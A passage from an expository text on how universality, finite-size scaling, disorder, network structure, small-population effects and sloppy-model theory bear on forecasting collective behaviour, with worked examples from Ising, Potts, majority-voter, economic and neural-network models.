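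The exponent 1/ν also distinguishes the two classes for the model in Lima's *Three-state majority-vote model on square lattice* (2011). The measured γ/ν of 1.77 ± 0.03 fits both classes, but the measured 1/ν of 1.03 ± 0.05 excludes percolation. Measuring a second exponent that differs widely between the candidates is better than further refining one that barely differs.

### Automated and Bayesian collapse

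Researchers long judged a collapse by eye. *Fluids with quenched disorder* (2010) warns that seemingly good collapses appear over a range of parameter values. *A Measure of data-collapse for scaling* proposed a number to measure the remaining mismatch, so that a computer could search for the exponents that minimize it. *autoScale.py* (Melchert, 2009) provided a program that automates such a search.

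Nobody knows the shape of f in advance. The usual choice was a polynomial, but a low-degree polynomial fits only a narrow region around Tc, and a high-degree one also fits the noise. Harada (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in the Scaling Analysis of Critical Phenomena*, assumed only that f is smooth. The method treats the rescaled points as a sample from a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves in which nearby points tend to have similar heights. It then calculates how probable the data are for each choice of Tc and exponents, which gives a range of plausible values as well as a best one. For the two-dimensional Ising model, with L from 64 to 256, it gave γ/ν = 1.74 ± 0.02.

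Harada also took the curve inferred from square lattices, stretched its axes, and laid it over data from triangular lattices. The curve matched the data well. This is a stricter test of universality than comparing exponents, because a whole curve has to match.

The computation required by the Gaussian-process method grows as the cube of the number of data points. Yoneda and Harada replaced the Gaussian process with a small neural network, for which the computation grows only in proportion to that number. For the Ising model, the network gave 1/ν = 0.991 ± 0.002, compared with 0.989 ± 0.005 for the older method on the same data. The new estimate differs from the exact value of 1 by more than four times its stated error. They estimated that error by *bootstrap*, refitting many random resamples of the data, which captures the scatter in the data but not a bias that every resample shares.

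Recent papers deal with limited system size in different ways. *DysonNet* (2026) estimates error both by leaving out one system size at a time and by bootstrap, and reports the larger estimate. *Experimental Observation of Error-Resilience Phase Transition on Superconducting Quantum Processor* (2026) fits three order parameters at once and requires them to share a critical point. *Dynamical scaling method improved by a deep learning approach* (2026) avoids finite-size effects by following how a very large system relaxes over time. It recovers the critical temperature of the two-dimensional Ising model to about one part in two million, but does not give exponents because the method omits corrections at short times.

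### Ways to be misled

Large systems take a lot of computing time to simulate. Chatelain (2022), in *Finite-Size Scaling of the majority-voter model above the upper critical dimension*, notes that relaxation time at the critical point grows slightly faster than L² when units flip one at a time. Doubling the width L in three dimensions therefore requires eight times as many units and more than four times as many updates of each. Many studies cover much less than a tenfold range of sizes. *The impact of social noise on the majority rule model* (2023) placed an opinion model in the three-dimensional Ising class using lattices from 15 to 35 units wide. The leading correction in that class, which shrinks as L^(−0.83), only halves over this range, so a fitted power law can easily absorb part of it. The reported exponents (0.630, 0.326 and 1.237) match the Ising values to about three decimals, which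 is closer than such sizes can justify. The model plausibly belongs to the Ising class, but the closeness of this match is not independent evidence that it does.

Neglecting corrections to scaling may have led researchers to report a universality class that does not exist. In the majority-voter model, a unit adopts the majority state of its neighbours with probability (1 + x)/2 and otherwise takes the opposite state. The model lacks detailed balance. In 2008 Yang, Kim and Kwak simulated it in three to seven dimensions and reported that its exponents differed from those of the Ising model below six dimensions. Acuña-Lara and Sastre (2012), in *Critical phenomena of the Majority voter model*, repeated the three-dimensional case with L from 12 to 28 and up to 160 runs at each setting. They multiplied each power law by 1 + aL^(−ω) to allow for the leading correction.

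| Three dimensions | ν | β | γ | (2β + γ)/ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 0.63 ± 0.01 | 0.38 ± 0.01 | 1.32 ± 0.03 | 3.30 ± 0.01 |
| Acuña-Lara and Sastre | 0.626 ± 0.011 | 0.331 ± 0.034 | 1.222 ± 0.023 | 3.008 ± 0.055 |
| Ising | 0.6302 | 0.3267 | 1.2372 | 3 |

The problem could have been noticed in 2008 from the last column. In the Ising class, the combination in that column equals the dimension of space, so 3.30 would imply 3.3 dimensions. The new estimate of β is too imprecise to exclude the old one by itself, so the case for the Ising class depends on all the exponents together.

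Chatelain later simulated the majority-voter and Ising models in two to seven dimensions, using the same kind and number of updates for both. In six dimensions, γ/ν was 3.17 ± 0.04 for the majority-voter model and 3.08 ± 0.04 for the Ising model, where theory predicts 3. Both estimates are too high, presumably because the lattices were at most 12 units wide. Running a model of known class under the same conditions shows how large such errors are. The two models agreed within their errors in every dimension except four, where theory predicts extra logarithmic factors. Matching the simulations made the estimates less precise. In two dimensions, γ/ν was 1.72 ± 0.19 for the majority-voter model, which is too uncertain to distinguish the Ising class from percolation.

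A *crossover* misleads in a different way, because the small systems actually follow another universality class. Suppose that each unit on a square lattice responds to the average of all units within 50 steps. On a lattice 20 units wide, every unit influences every other, and doubling the width only doubles the susceptibility peak. On lattices many thousands of units wide, doubling the width multiplies the peak by a factor approaching 3.36. A researcher who stopped at a width of 40 would report mean-field exponents, which would be correct for populations of that size.

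A discontinuous transition can also be mistaken for a continuous one. In the Potts model each unit takes one of q states, and agreement between neighbours lowers the energy. On a square lattice the transition is continuous for q up to 4 and discontinuous for q = 5, but for q = 5 the correlation length at the transition is about 2,500 units. Iino, Morita and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting signals of weakly first-order phase transitions in two-dimensional Potts models*, simulated q = 5 with L from 24 to 256. The data collapsed well, with ν = 0.61 ± 0.05 and β = 0.070 ± 0.008. The correct values for a discontinuous transition in two dimensions are 0.5 and 0.

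Iino and colleagues found two warning signs. Their estimates of ν from successive pairs of sizes kept drifting, and extrapolating the drift gave 1/ν ≈ 2.23, above the maximum of 2 for a continuous transition in two dimensions. A quantity related to the Binder cumulant also collapsed only very close to the transition, whereas for q = 4 it collapsed over a broad range. As another check, *Diagnosing weakly first-order phase transitions by coupling to order parameters* (2021) applies a bias that favours order and tracks the exponent of the response as the bias weakens. For q = 5 and 6 this exponent peaks and then drifts towards zero, and the peak occurs where the correlation length is hundreds of times shorter than at the transition.

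A fit can also be too flexible. If the scaling function can vary freely with L, any data will collapse, as Harada (2014) points out in *Kernel method for corrections to scaling*. The paper's version of the Gaussian-process method therefore restricts the correction to a simple power of L. It then needs very precise data, with errors below about a tenth of the correction.

Another defence is to fit fewer parameters. *Percolation and Criticality in Hyperuniform Networks* (2026) measures ν separately and adjusts only the critical point during the collapse. *Overcoming critical slowing down in frustrated spin systems by learned multiscale sampling* (2026) fixes the exponents at their Ising values and checks whether the data collapse onto a single curve. Fixing the exponents tests a proposed class more fairly than fitting them freely, but it needs a rival class that fails the same test. One can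 also drop the smallest system sizes one by one and check whether the estimates change, as *Quantum conditional mutual information as a probe of measurement-induced entanglement phase transitions* (2025) does.

### The membership problem

A forecaster can borrow exponents from a simpler model only once the universality class is known. For fluids and magnets, symmetry and dimension usually determine the class. For systems that need not obey detailed balance, Grinstein, Jayaprakash and He conjectured in 1985 that models with two symmetric states and units that flip one at a time belong to the Ising class. The majority-voter results on regular lattices support this conjecture, but Acuña-Lara and Sastre cite simulations on irregular networks that gave other exponents. *The phase diagram and critical behavior of the three-state majority-vote model* (2013) concludes that the same rule falls into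 different classes on a square lattice, on random graphs and in a fully connected population.

For a new kind of agent, the features that determine the universality class may be unknown. The agents may favour one of two options even though nobody wrote that preference into a rule, or be influenced by others at unexpected distances. Researchers then usually find the class by simulating the population, which universality was supposed to make unnecessary. The same difficulty affects the exponents measured on lattices of language-model agents.

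Small simulations can predict the behaviour of large populations, which still greatly reduces the computation needed. Harada's 2014 method used three-dimensional Ising lattices 12 to 32 units wide and obtained 1/ν = 1.587 ± 0.002. Hasenbusch had obtained 1.5873 ± 0.0006 with lattices up to 360 units wide, the largest of which contained about 1,400 times as many units as Harada's largest. The small lattices also gave the critical temperature, which the universality class does not determine, to about one part in 100,000.

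Extrapolating to larger lattices magnifies an error in the exponent only slowly. If γ/ν is uncertain by 0.02, the predicted peak for a lattice 32 times wider is uncertain by about 7 per cent. The prediction can still fail if a new effect appears only at larger scales. In the five-state Potts model, a forecaster who trusted the collapse up to L = 256 would predict that order fades smoothly in a very large lattice, but it disappears in a jump.

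## How disorder, long-range interaction and small numbers break universality

Most of the exponents given so far describe uniform systems, in which very many identical units interact with their near neighbours. Few real populations fit this description. Members differ, some links are stronger than others, influence can reach across long distances, and a group may have only thirty members. Some of these departures only shift the threshold. Others change the system's universality class or remove the transition, and a short calculation often shows which effect to expect.

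### Uneven links

An Ising system has *quenched disorder* if the strengths of its links vary randomly from place to place but stay fixed over time. In 1974 A. B. Harris worked out when such disorder affects the critical exponents.

Near the critical point, the system behaves like a collection of patches about one correlation length ξ wide. In d dimensions a patch contains roughly ξ^d links, and the average of that many independent values typically misses the overall mean by an amount proportional to ξ^(−d/2). The local critical temperature therefore varies from patch to patch by a similar amount. Meanwhile, the distance of the whole system from its critical point shrinks as ξ^(−1/ν), which is just the definition of ν turned round. If the variation between patches shrinks faster than this distance, all the patches end up on the same side of the transition and the disorder averages out. This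 requires d/2 > 1/ν, or

dν > 2.

In the three-dimensional Ising class, dν is 3 × 0.63 = 1.89, which is below 2, so disorder affects the critical behaviour. The transition stays sharp but its exponents change. Vojta, in *Rare region effects at classical, quantum, and nonequilibrium phase transitions*, gives ν ≈ 0.684 for an Ising magnet with some of its atoms missing. This raises dν to 3 × 0.684 = 2.05, so the new class satisfies the criterion.

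The change can remain hidden until the system is very large. In the three-dimensional Ising class, the variation between patches, relative to the distance from the critical point, grows by only about 6 per cent each time the scale doubles, so it takes 38 doublings to grow tenfold. If the links are only slightly uneven, a simulation of any feasible size will show the exponents of the uniform system. In the XY class, dν is 2.015, just above the threshold of 2, and the disorder fades by less than 1 per cent per doubling.

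When the criterion fails, the transition may have a new set of exponents. *On the critical behavior of disordered quantum magnets* lists two other possibilities, that the critical point lacks ordinary power laws or that the transition is no longer sharp. Directed percolation fails the criterion in one, two and three dimensions, and Vojta reports that in one dimension the disorder grows without limit as the scale increases. Relaxation times then grow exponentially with a power of the correlation length. This sensitivity to disorder may help explain why experimenters took so long to find a clear example of the directed percolation class.

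The Harris criterion covers only typical patches. A large system also contains *rare regions*, large areas where the links happen to be unusually strong. Suppose a contagion is dying out in the population as a whole but can persist in such a region. The chance of finding a region of volume V falls as e^(−pV), where p depends on the density of weak spots, while the time the contagion survives there grows as e^(aV). At time t, only regions larger than (ln t)/a are still active, so total activity falls as t^(−p/a), far more slowly than the exponential decay of a uniform population. The exponent p/a is not universal.

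In most equilibrium systems, rare regions affect static quantities so little that no one has measured the effect. But they destroy the sharp transition if each can order by itself. This happens in a three-dimensional Ising magnet whose coupling varies from layer to layer but is constant within a layer. Each strongly coupled slab is a two-dimensional system and can order by itself, so different slabs order at different temperatures and the magnet has no single critical point.

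### Differences in individual preference

Random preferences are more disruptive than random links because each preference favours one state over the other. In the *random-field Ising model*, each unit has a fixed preference of typical size h for one of two states, and the preferences average to zero over the population. In 1975 Yoseph Imry and Shang-keng Ma asked whether such a population can still become ordered.

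If everyone in a population is in state +1, switching a region L units wide to −1 creates disagreement along its boundary, with a total strength of about J L^(d−1), where J is the strength of a link. The L^d preferences inside the region do not cancel exactly. Their sum is typically about h L^(d/2) in size, and it favours −1 in half of all regions. In those regions, the preferences outweigh the disagreement when L is large if d/2 exceeds d − 1, that is, if d is below 2.

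In one dimension, the boundary energy of a flipped region of width L stays constant while the energy gained from the random preferences grows as √L, so the order breaks up into stretches of about (J/h)² units, or about 100 if h is a tenth of J. In three dimensions the boundary energy grows as L² and the gain only as L^1.5, so order survives if the preferences are weak enough. In two dimensions both grow as L and the argument is inconclusive. Michael Aizenman and Jan Wehr proved in 1989 that order fails in two dimensions however weak the preferences are. They compared the free energies of the two ordered states. The boundary limits the difference to a fixed multiple of L. If the states were distinct, the random preferences would make the difference follow a bell curve of width proportional to L, which would sometimes exceed that limit, so the two states must be the same. A two-dimensional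 sample may still look ordered, because the size at which it breaks up grows exponentially with (J/h)².

Where order survives, the exponents change. Simulations of the random-field model in three dimensions give a ν of about 1.4, more than twice the ordinary Ising value.

The boundary argument does not apply if every unit responds to the population average. Suppose that half the units have a preference of +h and half −h. The mean-field equation becomes

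m = ½ tanh(bm + h) + ½ tanh(bm − h),

and its slope at m = 0 equals 1 when b = cosh²h. With h = 0.5, the threshold rises from 1 to 1.27, but the majority still grows as a square root above it. Once h exceeds about 0.66, the majority appears in a jump. If the preferences follow a bell curve instead, the transition stays continuous. So in this case one needs to know the shape of the distribution as well as its width.

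This result depends on balance between the two camps. Sarkanych, Sevinchan and colleagues (2024), in *Consensus decision making on a complete graph*, studied populations in which some agents give extra weight to others who share their preferred option. When the biased agents were split 60 to 40, the continuous transition disappeared, and the population usually behaved like an Ising system with a shared bias. Jumps occurred only in narrow ranges. In one case, the minority's bias strength had to lie between 0.54 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

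### Avalanches and abrupt social change

In the 1990s James Sethna, Karin Dahmen and colleagues used the random-field model to explain why a magnet crackles as an external field slowly reverses it. Each atom that flips can make others flip, and the noise comes from these *avalanches*. Bouchaud (2012), in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, applies the same model to decisions such as whether to buy a product or trust a bank. Agent i chooses +1 if

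f_i + F + Jm > 0,

where f_i is the agent's own preference, F is a public incentive that changes slowly, such as a falling price, and Jm is the pull of the average choice.

When one agent switches to +1, m rises by 2/N and everyone else's incentive to switch rises by 2J/N. On average, this makes n = 2Jρ more agents switch, where ρ is the density of preferences at the tipping point. If n is below 1, the avalanche stops after an average of 1/(1 − n) agents, which is 10 for n = 0.9 and 100 for n = 0.99. If n exceeds 1, an avalanche can sweep through the population. For preferences that follow a bell curve with standard deviation h, n first reaches 1 at J ≈ 1.25h. (Bouchaud's text gives 2.5, but his condition for the critical point implies half that.) On a cubic lattice the threshold is 0.46h per link, or about 2.8h for all six neighbours, so influence from neighbours alone has to be about twice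 as strong.

When J = 2h, for example, the share of adopters grows slowly to 17 per cent as the incentive F rises from a very low value, then jumps to 99 per cent when F reaches 0.37h. Without imitation, 64 per cent would have adopted by that point. If the incentive then falls, the population stays near full adoption until F reaches −0.37h. To predict the state of this population, a forecaster therefore has to know its history as well as the current incentive.

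The model makes a prediction that does not require knowing the distribution of preferences. Just below the threshold, the peak speed of change grows as 1/(J_c − J), where J_c is the critical strength of imitation, and the duration of the peak shrinks as (J_c − J)^(3/2). Across populations at different distances from the threshold, the peak speed should therefore vary as duration^(−2/3), whereas it would vary as duration^(−1) if people acted independently.

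Michard and Bouchaud tested this on three data sets in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*. They found exponents of −0.71 ± 0.11 for the fall in birth rates in European countries, −0.62 ± 0.07 for the spread of mobile phones in five of them, and −0.64 ± 0.07 for 17 endings of applause in a Paris concert studio. They could not use American crime figures because the states had all changed in much the same way.

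These results favour −2/3 over −1, but the evidence is weaker than the error bars suggest. The error bars include only the regression error, and the phone data consist of five points. Each measured speed or duration is uncertain by about 20 per cent, and random error in the durations flattens a fitted slope, so a true power of −1 would look closer to −2/3. Michard and Bouchaud concede that each fit alone is "perhaps not particularly impressive" and rely on the agreement between all three. They also found that some applause stopped almost at once, as the model predicts for strong imitation, although a shared cue such as the performer leaving the stage could have the same effect.

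### Long-range influence and networks

In many systems, influence weakens gradually with distance instead of stopping at the nearest neighbours. If it falls off as 1/r^(d+σ) in d dimensions, the exponents depend on σ. In a two-dimensional Ising system, they take mean-field values when σ is below 1 (as with 1/r^2.5), vary continuously with σ between 1 and 1.75 (as with 1/r^3.5), and match those of nearest-neighbour links above 1.75 (as with 1/r^4). Long-range influence can also create a transition. The one-dimensional Ising chain, which never orders with nearest-neighbour links, can order if influence falls off as 1/r² or more slowly.

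Networks raise a similar problem because some members have far more links than others. Dorogovtsev, Goltsev and Mendes, in *Ising Model on Networks with an Arbitrary Distribution of Connections*, found in 2002 that on a random network the critical temperature satisfies

tanh(1/T_c) = ⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩),

where k is the number of links of a unit and the angle brackets mean an average over units. If everyone has 10 links, T_c is about 9.0. If half have 2 links and half have 18, the average is still 10 but T_c rises to 15.4. Units with many links are more likely to be someone's neighbour, so they have a disproportionate influence.

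In a *scale-free* network, the share of units with k links falls as k^(−λ), and the exponents depend on λ.

| Tail exponent λ | Growth of the majority below T_c | Critical temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | (T_c − T)^(1/2), as in mean-field theory | Fixed |
| Between 3 and 5 | (T_c − T)^(1/(λ−3)) | Fixed |
| 3 | No critical point in an infinite network | Grows as ln N |
| Between 2 and 3 | No critical point in an infinite network | Grows as N^((3−λ)/(λ−1)) |

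The majority grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold at λ = 4 and as the square of that distance at λ = 3.5. *Ising critical exponents on random trees and graphs* (2012) later studied these exponents rigorously and also found that they depend on λ. At λ = 2.5, a network of a million units has a critical temperature ten times that of a network of a thousand, so a threshold measured in a small network is little help in predicting that of a large one unless one also knows λ.

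The shape of the network therefore has to be measured, like dimension, but it may add only one parameter. *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) describes a model in which each link is weakened by a factor (k₁k₂)^(−μ), where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of links at its two ends. On a network with tail exponent λ, this model has the same critical behaviour as one with equal links on a network with tail exponent (λ − μ)/(1 − μ), which is 5 when λ = 3 and μ = ½. The variation in link numbers and the variation in link strengths are thus combined in a single exponent. If no node can have more than a fixed number of links, ⟨k⁴⟩ stays finite and the mean-field exponents return.

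### Small populations

Small size blurs the threshold even in a uniform population, and for the mean-field model one can calculate by how much. The update rule given in the first section leads to a steady state in which, near the threshold, the probability of a majority m is proportional to

exp(−N[(1 − b)m²/2 + m⁴/12]).

At b = 1 the first term vanishes, so values of m are common as long as N m⁴/12 is not much more than 1, and the typical majority is of order N^(−1/4). The first term starts to matter when N(b − 1)m² is about 1 in magnitude, and substituting m ≈ N^(−1/4) gives |b − 1| ≈ N^(−1/2). When |b − 1| is smaller than this, the population behaves much as it does at the critical point.

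Above the threshold, chance can also reverse a majority. Bouchaud shows that the time needed to leave the less favoured of two stable states grows exponentially with N. The time between reversals also grows exponentially with N when the two majorities are equally favoured. An even split is improbable, which slows reversals by the factor given in the last two columns below.

| N | Width of critical region in b | Typical majority at b = 1 | Slowing at b = 1.1 | Slowing at b = 1.5 |
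|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 2 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 800 | 10^50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 10^29 | Over 10^500 |

When its members share no bias, a group of 100 at the threshold typically splits about 67 to 33, compared with 55 to 45 if they didn't influence one another. A single lopsided vote in such a group may show that members influence one another, but it doesn't show that the group is above the threshold or that the majority will last. At b = 1.1, an infinite population would hold a majority of 0.50 forever, while a group of 100 drifts between the two sides. At b = 1.5, the group of 100 keeps its majority for a very long time, but a group of 10 soon loses it.

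Looking for a critical exponent in a group of 100 also makes little sense, because the square-root law is accurate only for b below about 1.1, where chance dominates in a group of this size. With a million agents, about two powers of ten separate the point where chance starts to dominate from the point where the law fails.

The outcome in a small group can still be predicted, but only as a probability distribution. The formula above gives that distribution from b and N alone, and one can estimate b by showing individual agents different majorities and recording their choices. The prediction has a further error if each agent sees only some of the others. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), which applies a mean-field equation to debates among language models, estimates that this error is of order 1/z when each agent sees z others on a random network.

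A small population can show a transition that a large one lacks. In Robert Axelrod's model of culture, agents copy traits from neighbours who already resemble them. If traits also occasionally change at random, a population on a grid seems to have a critical rate of random change that separates a shared culture from a fragmented one. *Finite size effects in the dynamics of opinion formation* notes that this critical rate falls as 1/(N ln N) in two dimensions, so it tends to zero as the population size N grows.

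### Does heterogeneity defeat a coarse description?

Most of the results above count against the common objection that people differ in too many ways for a few parameters to describe them. Uneven links in a three-dimensional magnet replace one set of exponents with another, and an uneven network adds the parameter λ. In these cases, the forecaster has to know how the differences are distributed but not which unit has which value.

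Romero (2026), in *Conviction versus Conformity in a Random-Field Ising Electorate*, tested this on a model with several kinds of heterogeneity at once. Voters' preferences vary in strength, with values based on American survey data. Their ties also vary in strength, and some are antagonistic, pushing two voters apart. Romero asked how strong preferences must be, relative to ties, to account for half of the total energy. This is close to the point where half of the voters whom social pressure had held against their own preference have switched to it.

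The theory used only the distributions of preferences, tie strengths and numbers of ties, and had no fitted parameters. Romero recorded its predictions for 21 combinations of network density and antagonism before computing the exact answers. The predictions were within 10 per cent of those answers in 19 cases, with a median error of 3 per cent across all 21. This shows that a coarse description of a heterogeneous model can work, but the comparison was with simulations of at most a few hundred voters and does not show that the model describes real elections.

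When a fifth of the ties were antagonistic, every prediction was too low. Antagonistic ties create *frustration*, in which no arrangement satisfies every tie, and a frustrated system can have many different arrangements of nearly equal energy. Frustration also affected which side won. In dense networks with few antagonistic ties and weak preferences, nearly everyone agreed, and the side favoured by the sum of all preferences won in 93 to 100 per cent of cases. In frustrated networks, that side won about half the time.

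## Sloppy models: why outputs depend on few parameter combinations

Universality applies near critical points, and most populations that a forecaster cares about are not near one. There is a second reason to expect that a few parameters can be enough for prediction, and it doesn't require a critical point. It comes from systems biology, where researchers model the reactions inside a cell with large sets of equations. Fitting such a model to data usually leaves most of its reaction rates very uncertain, yet the fitted model can still predict well. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) reviews the explanation, which is that only a few combinations of parameters have much effect on the outputs, and the data determine those few. Researchers call a model with this property *sloppy*.

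### How much the outputs reveal

The *Fisher information matrix* measures how easily one can tell two nearby parameter settings apart from a model's outputs. Suppose that a model has parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and assigns a probability P(x) to each possible observation x. The entries of the matrix are

g_ij = ⟨(∂ ln P/∂θ_i)(∂ ln P/∂θ_j)⟩,

where the angle brackets mean an average over the observations that the model predicts. If the model predicts a number y(t) at each of several times, and every measurement has an independent, bell-curved error of size σ, this becomes

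g_ij = (1/σ²) Σ (∂y/∂θ_i)(∂y/∂θ_j),

with the sum running over the times. A small change in the parameters then moves the outputs by a distance ds, in units of the measurement error, where ds² = Σ g_ij dθ_i dθ_j. If ds is 0.1, one would have to repeat the experiment about 100 times to see the change as clearly as one sees a change of ds = 1 in a single experiment.

The eigenvectors of the matrix are directions in parameter space. A small step along one of them moves the outputs by √λ times the step's length, where λ is its eigenvalue. Directions with large eigenvalues are *stiff*, and those with small eigenvalues are *sloppy*.

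For example, suppose that two substances decay at rates u and v, and that an instrument measures only their total,

y(t) = e^(−ut) + e^(−vt),

at times 0.5, 1 and 2. At u = 1 and v = 1.2, with σ = 1, the formula gives g_uu = 0.301, g_vv = 0.199 and g_uv = 0.243. The eigenvalues are 0.498 and 0.00137, a ratio of about 364 to 1. The stiff combination is 0.78u + 0.63v, which is roughly the average rate, and the sloppy one is 0.63u − 0.78v, which is roughly the difference. If each measurement has an error of 0.01, the data determine the stiff combination to about ±0.014 and the sloppy one only to about ±0.27.

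| Time | u = 1, v = 1.2 | Both rates raised: u = 1.1, v = 1.3 | Rates moved apart: u = 0.92, v = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.155 | 1.099 | 1.153 |
| 1 | 0.669 | 0.605 | 0.671 |
| 2 | 0.226 | 0.185 | 0.233 |

Raising both rates by 0.1 changes every output by at least 0.04. Raising one and lowering the other changes no output by more than 0.007, because the slower decay of one substance offsets the faster decay of the other. If the instrument measured each substance separately, g_uv would be zero and the eigenvalues would be 0.301 and 0.199. The sloppiness in this example comes from observing only the sum.

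Larger models show the same effect more strongly. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 systems biology models in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007). Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) recount in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* that all 17 had the same kind of spectrum, with each eigenvalue smaller than the last by a roughly constant factor. There is thus no sharp line between stiff and sloppy combinations, and the number of parameters that matter depends on the accuracy needed. When the eigenvalues span a factor of ten billion, measuring the sloppiest combination as precisely as the stiffest would take ten billion times as much data.

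### Coarse observation

In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) asked whether the simple laws of physics arise in the same way. They calculated the Fisher information at different levels of detail for two models that physicists already know how to simplify.

In the first model, particles start at one point on a line. At each step, a particle stays where it is or hops up to three sites in either direction, and seven parameters give the rates of these seven moves. After one step, the density at each site equals one of the parameters, so an observer can measure each parameter separately, and all seven eigenvalues are equal. If the observer looks only after several steps, the eigenvalues spread over many powers of ten. The stiffest direction changes the total number of particles (the seven rates need not add up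 to 1), the next changes the average drift, and the third changes the rate of spreading. These are the three terms of the diffusion equation. The remaining four directions affect only finer features of the density's shape, which become harder to measure as the number of steps grows.

Raju and colleagues later calculated how fast this information disappears when an observer sees a moving particle only at every nth step. Information about the drift stays the same, since the drift depends only on the start and end points. Information about the variance of a step falls to 1/n of its original value, and information about its lopsidedness falls to 1/n².

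The second model was a two-dimensional Ising model, 64 units wide and at its critical point, with 13 parameters for the field and for couplings between near and slightly more distant neighbours. Machta and colleagues generated the data from the full model, then coarsened the observations by keeping only the units on one colour of a checkerboard and repeating this with the units that remained. The two largest eigenvalues, which correspond to the temperature and the field, hardly changed, while the others shrank at every step.

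Machta and colleagues conclude that neither model is sloppy when observed in full. This is true of the hopping model, but the Ising model had two large eigenvalues before coarsening, because correlations at its critical point span the whole lattice. Coarsening created the hierarchy among the remaining parameters. Machta and colleagues also note that experiments designed to measure one parameter at a time should show no hierarchy, as in the decay example.

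### The shape of the possible predictions

The decay model gives three outputs for each choice of u and v, so each choice corresponds to a point in three-dimensional space. These points form a curved surface, which Quinn and colleagues call the *model manifold*. Swapping u and v leaves the outputs unchanged, so the surface folds onto itself along the line u = v. It also has edges where one rate is zero or infinite.

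The fold and the edges are simpler models with one parameter fewer. At the fold the model becomes 2e^(−ut), and where v is infinite it becomes e^(−ut). This suggests a way to simplify a model:

1. Start at the best fit and follow the sloppiest direction along the manifold until it reaches a boundary.
2. Replace the model with the simpler one at that boundary, and refit it.
3. Repeat until the fit becomes unacceptable.

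The example lies close to the fold. The one-parameter model 2e^(−1.095t) matches all three outputs to within 0.003, so nobody could tell that there were two rates from measurements with an error of 0.01 each. Quinn and colleagues report that the method has greatly simplified models of power networks and cells, and that the simplified models match those that experienced scientists had devised.

The manifolds of sloppy models are long in one direction, narrower in the next, and so on, a shape Quinn and colleagues call a *hyperribbon*. They prove that it must arise in a wide class of models whose outputs vary smoothly with whatever the experimenter controls, such as time. To see why, suppose an output is a power series in x, where x lies between −1 and 1, and the coefficient of x^k is at most c/3^k in size, whatever the parameters. The terms from x⁵ onwards then add up to less than 1 per cent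 of c, so the first five coefficients determine the whole curve to that accuracy, even if the model has a thousand parameters.

This proof makes sloppiness less surprising and less informative. A wrong model with smooth outputs will be sloppy too, so finding a few stiff combinations is no evidence that the model describes its subject correctly.

### An artificial economy

*Agent-based models* simulate many interacting agents, and often have too many parameters to explore one by one. In *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models*, Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues (2021) studied one called Mark-0, in which firms hire, fire, set prices and borrow by rules of thumb. It has 14 parameters and four long-run regimes: full employment, full unemployment, residual unemployment, and high employment interrupted by crises that the economy generates itself.

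They changed each parameter by a small percentage, measured how much the simulated outputs changed over 20 random runs, and built a matrix equivalent to the Fisher information. In the full-employment regime, two eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, which clustered near a hundred-thousandth of the largest. The parameters would have to move about 300 times as far along the sloppiest direction as along the stiffest to change the outputs equally. Several standard macroeconomic models, with 9 to 51 parameters, were sloppy too. Their stiff directions mostly involved the random shocks that the modeller feeds in from outside, and the parameters for economic behaviour usually had little effect.

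In Mark-0, the stiffest direction tended to point towards the nearest boundary between regimes. A single large step along it took the economy from full employment to residual unemployment, or from full unemployment to recurring crises. A step of the same size in the sloppiest direction changed almost nothing. The analysis also showed that households' propensity to consume affects these transitions, an effect overlooked in an earlier study of the model.

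Naumann-Woleske and colleagues then built a search that repeatedly steps along stiff directions to discover a model's regimes. It worked well from some starting points when they varied two or three parameters. When they varied all 14, the most successful starting point no longer led to full employment, and another led only to different levels of residual unemployment. They attribute these failures to their measure of change, which compares unemployment month by month and so counts a slight shift in the timing of crises as a large change, even though the regime is the same.

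The stiff directions also differed between regimes, so Mark-0 has no single short list of important parameters. Bouchaud (2024), in *Navigating through Economic Complexity*, therefore recommends mapping a model's regimes before fitting it to data. Small parameter errors have small effects well inside a regime, but near a boundary a small error in a stiff combination can put the forecast in the wrong regime, so the outcome can be hard to predict even when few parameters matter.

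### Trained neural networks

A neural network learns by adjusting its *weights*, and it may have millions of them. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained networks in 2,296 configurations to sort small photographs into ten classes. The configurations differed in architecture, size, training method and random starting weights. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave them 151,407 models. They described each model by the probabilities it gave to the ten classes for each of 50,000 photographs, which takes 450,000 numbers. They then calculated how far apart the models' predictions were.

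Three dimensions captured 76 per cent of the structure in these distances, and 50 captured 98 per cent. For photographs that the networks had not trained on, the figures were 63 and 95 per cent. Architecture had the largest effect on the path a network took, followed by the optimization method. A larger network followed much the same path as a smaller one with the same type of architecture, but faster. However, networks with the same configuration but different starting weights did not share a few directions in weight space.

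Deep networks can fit even random labels, so a lack of flexibility can't explain this result. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, argue that the task causes it, and work out the details for linear models. The inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in the rest, with strengths λ that fall by a constant factor from one direction to the next. Each training step multiplies the error in a direction by 1 − αλ, where α is the step size. Suppose α is 0.5 and the strengths are 1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02. After 20 steps, the error has almost vanished in the first direction and has fallen to 2, 23, 60 and 82 per cent of its starting value in the others. Training has therefore changed the predictions mainly in the first few directions. More steps or a wider spread of starting weights would bring in more directions.

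The earlier experiments suggest that the data are only part of the cause. When Mao and colleagues trained networks on artificial inputs that varied equally in all directions, the paths still had few effective dimensions. They attribute this partly to starting all networks near the same point, as is usual, where they assign every class about the same probability. The low dimension is thus specific to a particular task and way of training, and networks may not behave as simply on other tasks or when they interact with one another.

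### Units, outputs and new conditions

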